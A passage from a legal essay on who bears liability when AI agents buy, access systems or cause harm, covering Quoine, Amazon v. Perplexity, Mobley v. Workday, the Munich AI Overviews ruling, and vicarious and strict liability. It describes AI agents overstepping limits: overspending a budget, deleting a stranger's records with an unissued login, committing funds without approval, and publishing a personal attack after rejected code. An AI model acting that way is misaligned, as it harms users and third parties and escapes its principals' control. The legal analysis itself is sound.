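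The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally calculated its prices from other offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written most of the program, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few offers to calculate from. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth around 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breaking the exchange's terms, under which a filled order was "irreversible".

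Quoine's main defence was that its customers had bought by mistake. Singapore law treats a contract as void if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set the contract aside if the first side didn't know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. No human on either side knew about these trades as they happened, so it was unclear whose knowledge should count.

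The majority looked at the programmer's knowledge and intentions, from the writing of the program up to the moment of the contract. They asked whether the programmer, Boonen, had set the price when he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he chiefly wanted to keep the program running when the market was thin, and the majority saw no reason to disagree. They also held that the customers had made no mistake about a term of the contract. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but both programs had placed the orders they were designed to place.

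Quoine lost the contract claim by four judges to one. The trial dealt only with liability, so the courts had not yet assessed damages. The trial judge had declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen had in effect answered that question at 6.15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine undo the trades because both sides could see at once that something had gone badly wrong, and nobody had yet relied on the trades to their detriment.

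The majority repeatedly tied their test to deterministic programs, which always respond to the same input in the same way. Asking what Boonen had in mind makes some sense because he chose the number 10. The people who train a language model don't choose a price for anybody's paper, so a court would find nothing relevant in their intentions. The majority also mentioned the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", which for an AI agent could mean the business that uses it. Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents, and Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law resembles it because both depend on what the other party should have known.

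*Quoine* concerned conventional trading software. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity does involve an AI agent, Comet, which shops through its users' Amazon accounts. But as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describe it, the dispute is about whether Comet may log in without Amazon's permission, not whether users must pay for what it buys.

### Does Ada owe $18,000?

In the first case, the seller didn't know about the limit, charged its normal price and saw nothing odd in a print shop ordering that much paper. Under the tool theory, the order is Ada's, and section 14 defeats the objection that nobody read it. Under the rules of authority, the AI agent had no actual authority to spend $18,000 but probably had apparent authority, if the seller thought about authority at all.

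Ada could still argue mistake, but she is probably bound by the deal. American law, as the Restatement (Second) of Contracts summarises it, lets a party cancel a contract over its own mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake makes the deal materially worse for it and it did not bear the risk. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement must be unconscionable. Ada has a stronger argument than the customers in *Quoine*, because her software didn't follow her instructions. But the seller had no reason to know that, and the paper is worth the $18,000 price, so enforcement is unlikely to be unconscionable. A court would also be likely to put the risk on Ada, because she chose the software and gave it access to an uncapped payment account.

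Ada does not necessarily owe the full $18,000. If she accepts the paper, she owes the price. If she repudiates the order before it ships, American sales law usually lets the seller recover its losses rather than the price, since it can sell ordinary paper to someone else. If the seller resells the paper for $17,000, Ada might owe around $1,000 plus expenses, or the seller's lost profit if it could have supplied both customers. The no-returns policy hurts her mainly after delivery, which is another reason to check an AI agent's orders the day it places them.

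The answer changes with what the seller knew:

| What the seller knew | Tool theory plus mistake | Authority | Article 8, where enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Ada is probably bound | Ada is probably bound, through apparent authority | Ada is bound |
| No stated limit, but Ada had never ordered more than $1,500 of paper | Ada may be able to cancel, if the seller had reason to suspect an error | Apparent authority is doubtful | Ada may escape, if the seller should have realised and she could not have expected the order |
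| The $2,000 limit | Ada can probably cancel | Ada is not bound unless she ratifies | Ada escapes, if she could not reasonably have expected the order |

If the seller knew the limit, Ada's simplest defence is that her AI agent lacked authority. The seller could not reasonably have believed in a power it knew she had withheld, so she does not have to prove a mistake or show that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. This is a good reason for courts to keep the authority rules available by analogy, even though the AI agent is not a legal agent.

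It is harder to decide what the seller knew when the seller uses software too. Suppose Ada's AI agent mentioned its $2,000 budget to the seller's automated sales assistant, and no human read the exchange. Under section 15 of UETA, a message can count as received even if no individual is aware of it. Receipt is not quite the same as knowledge, but a seller that lets software negotiate for it should not be able to plead ignorance of what the buyer told that software. Otherwise companies could avoid the legal consequences of knowing something by automating their sales. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik raised a similar worry about *Quoine*, as the court noted: if only a human's knowledge at the moment of contracting counted, anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the law of mistake.

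### Published limits and proof of delegation

Stating her limit in the order itself would protect Ada much better than posting it on the print shop's website. The seller cannot process the order without receiving the limit, whereas a website notice would do little against a seller that never visited the site and had no reason to. Desai and Riedl's suggestion that sellers demand this information from AI agents would therefore matter legally as well as technically, because a seller that asked for the limit and ignored the answer could hardly claim to have been misled.

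Ada and the seller could go further and agree to check every order against a limit that she has digitally signed. Under section 10 of UETA, if one party follows an agreed error-checking procedure and the other skips it, the first party can cancel if the procedure would have let the other catch the error. The seller might object that the section covers errors in transmission between the parties, but this one arose when the AI agent decided what to buy. The drafters' comments partly support Ada, because they would apply the same rule to errors by electronic agents where the parties have agreed on a procedure.

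Existing technical credentials are a poor substitute for such an agreement. Blycha, Myint and colleagues point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current protocols can show that an AI agent has technical permission to act, but not what legal authority it acts under or whether anyone validly granted that authority. A working token for Ada's payment account would not prove what she wanted the agent to do, just as the PocketOS token did not prove what Crane wanted.

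A useful proof of delegation would identify Ada, state what the AI agent may buy and for how much, and let the seller check that she has not withdrawn it. A seller that accepted an order above the stated amount would do so at its own risk. The proof would also protect careful sellers. If Ada signed a credential for $20,000 but privately told her AI agent to stop at $2,000, the seller could rely on the credential, and she would have to pay for the paper.

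## Does the law treat the user or the company behind the agent as the one acting?

An AI agent cannot be a legal agent, but its provider can be one because the provider is a legal person. On this reading, Ada hired the provider to buy paper, and the AI agent is equipment the provider uses. Similarly, when a customer places an order in a brokerage app, the firm acts as the customer's legal agent even if no human at the firm looks at the order.

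This would help Ada in two of her three cases. The secret commission in Event C would plainly breach the provider's duty of loyalty. In Event A the provider would have exceeded its authority, so Ada could claim her loss from it. If the order did not bind her, the seller could usually claim against the provider instead, which fills the gap Chesterman pointed out. The supplier in Event B would gain less, since it would still have to show that the provider had done something wrong.

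It is unclear whether the provider ever agreed to act for Ada. The provider may state in its terms that it sells access to software and acts for nobody. Under the Restatement, that label is not decisive, and a court would look at what the provider undertook to do. An advertisement promising that the product "does your buying for you" would help Ada's case, while a rule that she must approve each purchase would help the provider's. It is also doubtful whether Ada has enough control over the provider. She can tell it what to buy, but telling a courier company where to deliver does not alone make it the customer's legal agent.

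The remaining possibility is that the provider itself acts as a principal. Courts in California and Munich have recently had to decide in three disputes whether the user or the provider was the one acting, and they did not all reach the same answer.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how it shops:

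1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for the next step on the page.
4. The Assistant carries out the step in the browser, and the browser exchanges data with Amazon as any browser would.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not welcome in the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant its own "user-agent string", a label browsers send to websites, which would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon also tried technical blocks, which failed. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification. It complained that Perplexity, in its terms, claimed broad rights to collect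 customers' passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for their security. It also said that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

Amazon sued a few days later. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of trespass with "code rather than a lockpick", and that Perplexity called the legal threats bullying. Perplexity also said Amazon objected because people were using Comet to get away from the advertising on its pages. In its legal defence, Perplexity argued, "At bottom, the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

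The argument was about the word "access" because Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Under the provision Amazon used, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon also sued under California's equivalent, the CDAFA.

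In the first ruling, on 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is still going on. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon would probably succeed. She reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, and that a customer's permission to use the customer's own account was no substitute, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

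The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested one view of the facts, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then goes in. Tung added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to a report on Stockopedia.

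On 4 August the court vacated the injunction, holding that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon, with the Assistant's help. It found that Perplexity's computers did not communicate with Amazon's, because everything passed through the user's browser. It also rejected Amazon's fallback argument that Perplexity gained access through the Assistant. The Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon either, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access and the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (opinion quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

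The Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite result in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where it held a company liable under the CFAA after its systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges distinguished that case because Power Ventures' own systems had done this directly, without going through a user's machine. They found Perplexity closer to BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, although the Assistant was plainly more active than that extension.

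It also helped Perplexity that the CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a civil one, because courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim failed for much the same reason as the federal one. Apart from the merits, the judges thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Part of that evidence was that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the court that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

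As a reading of a hacking statute, this is sensible. As an account of who was acting, it is less convincing. The opinion itself, in an extract on Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), accepts that the Assistant depends on both "direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers". The user says what to buy, and Perplexity's servers work out what to click. The court broke the tie by looking at whose computer sent the requests to Amazon, which reveals very little about who made the decisions. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own data centre, the user would type the same request and get the same purchase, but Perplexity might now be the one with "access". (Cooley and other law firms have already drawn this lesson for developers.)

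The judges ruled narrowly. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and declined to say whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, "including tort claims". Greater control by the company or direct contact between servers might also change the result under the CFAA. So the decision does not settle the supplier's case in Event B. A broad reading would treat Ada as the person who entered the supplier's system, because the AI agent did so from her shop's computer, but hacking law also requires an intent that she did not have.

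### What Amazon did next

Amazon asked on 18 August for a rehearing by a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, and the case returned to the trial court, where Amazon has filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Perplexity's win depends on an account, based on an early record, of which computer communicated with which. A serious error in that account could reopen the CFAA claim.

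Amazon has also turned to contract law. The Ninth Circuit left this option open, saying in a footnote that its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ under the CFAA, but later won on its user agreement and obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

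The same weekend, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when AI agents do the buying. Amazon argues that an outside application that buys from a business for customers should identify itself and accept the business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that passwords and payment methods are kept in secure storage, where the agent cannot see them.

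People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If the customers agreed to the conditions, they are the ones in breach, which is a problem for the contract theory because Amazon presumably does not want to sue its customers. To hold Perplexity or Meta liable, Amazon must show that the company itself accepted the terms, or use a tort such as interfering with someone else's contract.

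Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users. If Perplexity avoids liability because its users accessed the site, Amazon might have claims against those users. Goldman is reluctant to let websites trap people with terms nobody reads, but he also recognises that Amazon had stated its wishes very clearly. Arguing that the customer acted is useful to a provider partly because the customer is not in court to dispute it.

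### Workday as the employers' legal agent

The company behind the software has so far fared worse in *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that scores, sorts and screens job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that the software discriminated based on race, age and disability, and he sued Workday rather than the employers who had turned him down.

Federal discrimination laws mainly regulate employers, and Workday was not going to employ Mobley. But the statutes define an employer to include the employer's agents, and on that basis the federal court in Northern California refused to dismiss the case in July 2024. The court rejected the theory that Workday was an "employment agency", since nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers. It accepted that Workday could be an agent, because employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates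 and advancing others (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

The court distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria. Under that distinction, an employer that uses a spreadsheet to remove applicants without a driving licence still makes the decision itself, while a system that recommends whom to interview, on grounds the employer did not choose, takes over part of the decision. The court did not have to decide whether software could be a legal agent, because the alleged agent was Workday, a company that can be sued.

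The ruling was based on Mobley's allegations, and Workday can still contest the facts. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

On 16 May 2025 the court let the age claims go forward as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday objected that its tools might affect applicants differently from one employer to the next, but the judge found that Mobley had adequately alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The ruling supports the argument for treating a provider as the one acting, because it ties the alleged wrong to the product that all the employers shared.

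The certification is conditional, and Workday may challenge it once both sides have exchanged evidence. Applicants aged 40 and over had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks. The case was still pending in late April, when the law firm Maynard Nexsen reviewed it in *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026). No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

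*Mobley* is encouraging for Ada because it shows a court willing to treat work as delegated to a company even when the company does that work with software. But the case concerns what a company owes to outsiders under statutes that expressly mention agents. It does not establish that Workday owes its customers loyalty or can bind them to contracts.

### Google's own statements

The Regional Court of Munich I went further, though its case concerned a system that writes answers rather than carrying out tasks. One of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under shifting names. On 28 May 2026, the court held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction (case 26 O 869/26; Vetrugno 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The injunction protects two Munich publishers,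 and Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Google argued that the AI-generated summaries were not its own statements. It said it only ran a search engine that automatically displayed other people's information, so it was liable only after someone told it about an obvious violation. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* describes this defence, which German courts had long accepted for ordinary search results.

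PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) draws on the written judgment for the judges' three reasons for refusing the privilege. First, the summaries use their own words. Second, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. Third, if the court treated them like search results, people they defamed would have no legal remedy, because no website had published the falsehood and could be sued for it.

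The court also considered who could have caught the mistake. Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* quotes a statement that only Google could compare the summary with the pages behind it. Google replied that readers can follow the links and check for themselves, but The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) notes that the court had already dismissed this argument. The links don't help a publisher whose potential customers read the word "scam" and look no further. Google told reporters that the ruling was not final, and Security Management (2026) reports that the company will appeal.

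The users who typed the searches rightly play little part in these cases, because someone who looks up a publisher has not asked for an accusation of fraud. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, by contrast, the users wanted the Assistant to go to Amazon, and the dispute was over whether it was allowed to.

### Why the courts chose differently

| Case | Act in question | Who performed it | Facts that mattered most |
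|---|---|---|---|
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Accessing a computer | The user | The user directed the task, and only the user's browser contacted Amazon |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Screening job applicants | Plausibly Workday, as the employers' agent | Employers handed over part of the decision |
| Munich, 26 O 869/26 | Making a false statement | Google | The text was new, no source contained it, and only Google could check it |

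The decisions are easier to reconcile than the last columns suggest, because each court considered a different act. One purchase by an AI agent may involve entering a website, choosing a seller, describing the goods and agreeing to pay. The same party need not have done all of these. A court could hold that Ada placed the order, but that the provider chose the seller and made any false statement about the paper.

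The two American cases are still in tension. In both, a company's system made choices within a task that a customer had set. The court in *Mobley* saw those choices as the reason to treat the company as the one acting, whereas the Ninth Circuit saw Perplexity's instructions as help given to the user. The different statutes explain much of the disagreement. Discrimination law mentions agents and aims to protect applicants, who cannot choose what software an employer uses. Violating the CFAA can lead to prison, and Amazon had other ways to protect itself, including its terms.

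For a tort claim, *Mobley* and the Munich judgment are therefore better guides than *Amazon v. Perplexity*. In both, the court considered what the company decided or produced, and whether it could have prevented the harm. The route a request takes through the internet matters under a law against breaking into computers, but it is a poor reason to make Ada pay for a deletion. All three rulings are provisional, though, and none involved an AI agent that acted against its user's instructions.

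### Shadow principals

The cases above assume that the user and the company can be told apart, but both may be giving an AI agent orders at once. Lee uses the term "shadow principals" for companies that keep control over an AI agent while it nominally works for the user, and proposes reforming agency law in response.

Event C shows why the term fits: the provider's hidden instructions and the developer's training both compete with what Ada asked for. If a principal is someone who gives instructions and can enforce them, Ada is one of three principals and probably the weakest.

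Agency law has long dealt with people who act for two principals. An estate agent may act for both the buyer and the seller of a house if both know about it and agree. Ada has not agreed to such an arrangement. Since the AI agent owes her no duties, the law would need to apply directly to the hidden principal.

Courts have occasionally found that one party was another's principal even though neither thought so. In *A. Gay Jenson Farms v. Cargill* (1981), Cargill, a grain company, had financed a small grain elevator and increasingly told it how to run its business. After the elevator collapsed owing farmers about $2 million, the Minnesota Supreme Court held Cargill liable as its principal because of that control, even though Cargill had thought of itself as a lender.

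The precedent does not quite fit AI, because the elevator was itself a company and could be Cargill's legal agent. A reform would have to give control over software similar consequences even with no legal agent in the middle. It would also need a limit, because every developer influences everything its model does. If influence were enough, Anthropic would be a principal in every purchase anyone made with Claude. A narrower rule could cover only whoever controlled the particular choice that caused the loss. It would clearly cover the provider that wrote the commission instruction, but probably not the developer that trained the model to follow providers' lawful instructions in general, unless the developer knew how this provider was using them.

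Under such a rule, Ada would still be bound by an ordinary order for paper, but the provider would be responsible for the $300. The rule would help her less in Event A, where nobody told the AI agent to spend $18,000 and it isn't obvious who was in control.

### When several companies' models work together

Suppose that Ada's provider has an AI agent that plans the purchase and passes the buying to a second company's AI agent, which runs on a third company's model. A fourth company supplies a browser, which runs in its data centre and logs in to sellers' websites.

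A test based on whose computer contacted the seller would treat the fourth company as the one acting, though it chose nothing and may not know that Ada exists. The Munich court's approach depends on who produced the harmful content and could have checked it, but here each company may see only what the previous one passed along. *Mobley* is a more useful starting point because it traces who delegated the work to whom. Ada gave the job to her provider, which gave part of it to someone else.

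Agency law covers this situation if the provider counts as Ada's legal agent. A legal agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The second company can be a subagent, although the software cannot. Ada would claim against her provider, which would then recover what it could from the second company under their contract.

This matters most when no single system does anything very strange. If the planning model passes on Ada's budget as "$2,000 per order" and the buying model then places nine orders for $2,000 each, every order is within the limit the buying model received, but Ada owes $18,000. The mistake is in one phrase of a message between two companies. Ada has never seen that message and has no right to demand it before a lawsuit. She should not have to find it to know whom to claim against. But her provider is responsible for the whole chain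 only if it agreed to act for her, and the provider writes the terms of that agreement.

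## Should an AI agent's wrongs be charged to someone, as an employee's are to the employer?

A provider can write terms that limit what it owes Ada, but the supplier in Event B never agreed to them. If a clerk in Ada's shop had deleted the supplier's records, the supplier could have sued Ada under *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), the form of vicarious liability that applies to employers. A similar rule for AI agents would let victims sue a defendant who may have money without proving that this defendant was careless.

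The rule that holds employers liable for their employees' wrongs does not cover AI agents because, as *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, points out, an AI is not a person and so cannot be an employee. Several scholars would apply the rule by analogy. As Brady explains in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis would treat AI that a company controls and profits from as the company's employee. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, adds a practical argument for extending the rule. If companies had to pay for their workers' mistakes but not for those of their AI agents, they would have one more reason to replace the workers.

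### How an employer comes to pay

The victim has to prove that the wrongdoer was an employee, that the employee committed a wrong, and that the wrong fell within the scope of the employment.

Courts distinguish employees from independent contractors mainly by control. The Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958) defines a "servant" as someone whose physical conduct in doing the work is subject to the employer's control or right to control. Because the right to control is enough, a driver whom nobody supervises can still be an employee. Courts also consider how much skill the job takes, how long the arrangement lasts and what relationship the parties thought they were creating. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* gives the example of an electrician fixing a store's lights. He sets his own hours and fees, brings his own tools and does the job as he sees fit, so he is typically a contractor,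 and the store would not usually have to pay for harm caused by his carelessness.

The wrong is most often negligence. If the employee was not at fault, the employer owes nothing under this rule.

The older Restatement limited the scope of employment to the kind of work the employee was hired to do, done roughly at the authorised time and place and at least partly for the employer's benefit, according to Employer-Employee Law's *Section 23 Restatement (Second) of Agency* (2008). The Restatement (Third) simplified this test by placing an act outside the scope if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Arizona's highest court adopted that version in 2012, in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc*.

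Lawyers traditionally call a small departure from the job a *detour* and a large one a *frolic*. If a delivery driver goes a few streets out of the way for coffee, that is a detour, and the employer remains liable for any accident. If the driver abandons the deliveries to visit a friend in another city, that is a frolic, and only the driver is liable. Disobeying instructions does not by itself make a frolic, so an employer cannot avoid liability for speeding drivers just by telling them not to speed.

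The employer owes the employee's whole share of the damages plus any share for its own fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on the employee and 45% on the employer. Under the Restatement's rule, the employer would owe 64% of the damages.

Employers are usually held liable for their workers' wrongs on the grounds that they choose, train and monitor those workers, that they can buy insurance, and that few workers could pay a large judgment themselves. These reasons don't depend on the worker having rights, so courts could apply the rule to AI agents without the rest of employment law. An AI agent doesn't need a minimum wage, protection from unfair dismissal, sick leave, a safe workplace or a union.

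### Lior's proposal for strict liability

Lior (2020) develops the employer analogy most fully, in *AI Entities as AI Agents*. Lior calls AI systems "judgment-proof", meaning that a victim who won in court could collect nothing from them, and therefore argues that the person or company in control should pay for the damage, however careful they were.

Lior prefers strict liability to negligence partly because of its effect on how much people use AI. Under negligence, a careful provider pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it can ignore them when deciding whether to run a thousand tasks a day or a million. Strict liability makes the provider pay for those accidents too, so each extra task raises its expected costs.

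The proposal also removes the scope-of-employment limit on liability. Human employees have lives of their own, but in Lior's account an AI system exists only to serve. It could therefore never go on a frolic (leave its work for purposes of its own), and whoever controls it would always be liable. Lior sees the danger as "excessive loyalty", where a system takes bizarre or extreme measures to finish its task, and cites Curtis Karnow's observation of robots that, when told to touch the left ear with the right hand, tried to reach it through the head.

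This describes Event B well, because the AI agent deletes a stranger's records to get an order through. It fits Event C less well, where the AI agent's loyalty to Ada is in doubt.

The larger difficulty is that Lior's proposal keeps little of the employment rule. It doesn't require the AI agent to have committed a wrong, and it doesn't limit liability to acts within the scope of the agent's work. Lior acknowledges that the principal's liability would technically be primary rather than vicarious, which matters for insurance because a policy may cover one and not the other. Lior also argues that strict liability is the right policy even if one rejects the analogy to an employee. The proposal therefore has to be justified as policy, and the analogy adds little support.

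Yavar Bathaee also supports vicarious liability for AI, but would limit it to critical uses and those likely to leave others bearing the losses when the AI fails. Lior replies that any opaque system can leave others with such losses, so the line would be hard to draw.

### Tools, shared plans and drift

*Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) keeps the limit on scope and relies on it heavily. Its framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's analysis of how people act together by fitting their plans to one another. Users often behave as if AI agents shared plans with them, though Yao does not claim that the agents really do. Harm follows when the two sides' plans diverge, and the appropriate legal doctrine depends on who was planning what.

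| Interaction | Who plans | Doctrine | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The user controls each step | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaborative planning, where the AI agent acts | The user sets the goal and the AI agent chooses the means | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or provider, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
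| Collaborative planning, where the human acts | The AI system recommends and a person decides | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The developer, if the system concealed its uncertainty; the person, if they ignored clear warnings |
| Autonomous drift | The AI agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it | Frolic and detour, followed by strict product liability | The developer |

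Yao takes one example of collaborative planning from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. Because Heyneman had chosen the goal but not the means, Yao compares the AI agent to a contractor. He then considers the responsibility of the companies that let it make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for approval.

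Yao's example of drift is a companion chatbot that gradually moves from ordinary conversation to encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves. No instruction connects what the user wanted with what the chatbot produced.

A single incident can also change category partway through. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about the work, which is collaborative planning. In Yao's view, the incident shifted towards drift when the agent responded to the rejection with an attack, and publishing the post without review was a separate design failure.

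To tell collaborative planning from drift, a court would read the AI agent's log for a human goal and a chain of steps connecting that goal to the harm. It would also check whether the harmful step was within the AI agent's permissions, and whether the AI agent did something risky without asking, such as an irreversible act or one affecting a stranger. A case counts as drift only if the AI agent pursued a new goal, so an unauthorised step towards the user's goal is still collaborative planning.

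This draws finer distinctions than Lior's proposal, but the employment doctrines explain only why the *user* is not liable. A human driver who goes on a frolic remains liable, but those doctrines leave no one liable when an AI agent drifts from its task, so Yao has to bring in product liability. The contractor comparison has the same gap unless the provider is the contractor, which is probably the best way to read it. Ada would then be like the store owner, and the provider, which does its work through software, would be like an electrician.

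### When has software been careless?

An employer is liable for a worker's act only if the act was a wrong, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce objected that an AI system cannot commit one. Lior avoids this problem by making liability independent of fault. Keeping a fault requirement would require a standard of care for software.

The simplest standard would be that of a reasonably careful person doing the same job. A court would ask whether the act would have been a wrong if a human worker had done it. Event B would clearly be a wrong under this standard, because a careful clerk does not use a login found in an old file to delete another company's records.

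Some wrongs require intention, not just carelessness. Ayres and Balkin's *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* starts from the problem that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, which might let the people who use them escape liability. A "reasonable AI" standard avoids this problem when it judges only outward conduct.

An employer is liable for an employee's careless act at work even if the employee has a good record. If a driver with twenty clean years runs a red light and causes an accident, the employer still pays. Under the same rule, a provider could not avoid liability by showing that its AI agent makes fewer mistakes overall than human clerks. This would be a middle position between negligence and strict liability, because the company would pay without being careless itself, but only for acts that fell below the standard of care.

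Comparing an AI agent's conduct with a person's works less well when the agent does things no person could, such as comparing ten thousand suppliers in a minute. Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, courts would instead judge the agent's design. The agent should describe its plan and get approval before a high-risk act. It should also disclose how uncertain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. Judges can assess these features without deciding what a reasonable language model would have done. Yao concedes that people may come to click "approve" out of habit, and that nobody has yet tested the standard against real cases.

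Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, go further in this direction and use an AI system's characteristics purely as evidence of human fault. Their framework has three parts:

- **Goal-directedness** is evidence of intent. A developer that rewarded a model for completing orders, with no penalty for breaking into other systems, has revealed something about its priorities.
- **Predictive processing** is evidence of what people could foresee. If the AI agent's log recorded that the deletion was irreversible, the company would find it hard to call the loss unforeseeable.
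- **Safety architecture** is evidence of care, or the lack of it. In Event B, nothing stopped the AI agent from using a login that nobody had given it.

For the last of these, they use Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of taking it, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose one order in 20,000 leads to a deletion that causes a $60,000 loss and that an approval step would have prevented. The expected loss is $3 per order, so the provider should add the step if it costs less than $3 per order on average. It almost certainly would, since the AI agent would need to ask only before deleting something.

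Mukherjee and Chang also examine a 2023 accident in which a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it. The sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but the software misclassified the collision and pulled the car over as usual. A court does not have to decide what the car "knew" to ask whether its makers should have planned for such a collision.

Their treatment of foresight goes too far in treating developers as knowing about the risks reflected in their training data, because data drawn from much of the public internet covers almost every risk anyone has written about. Logged warnings and failed tests are much better evidence of what a developer knew. A company might then prefer not to record warnings, but Yao would let courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled the logging.

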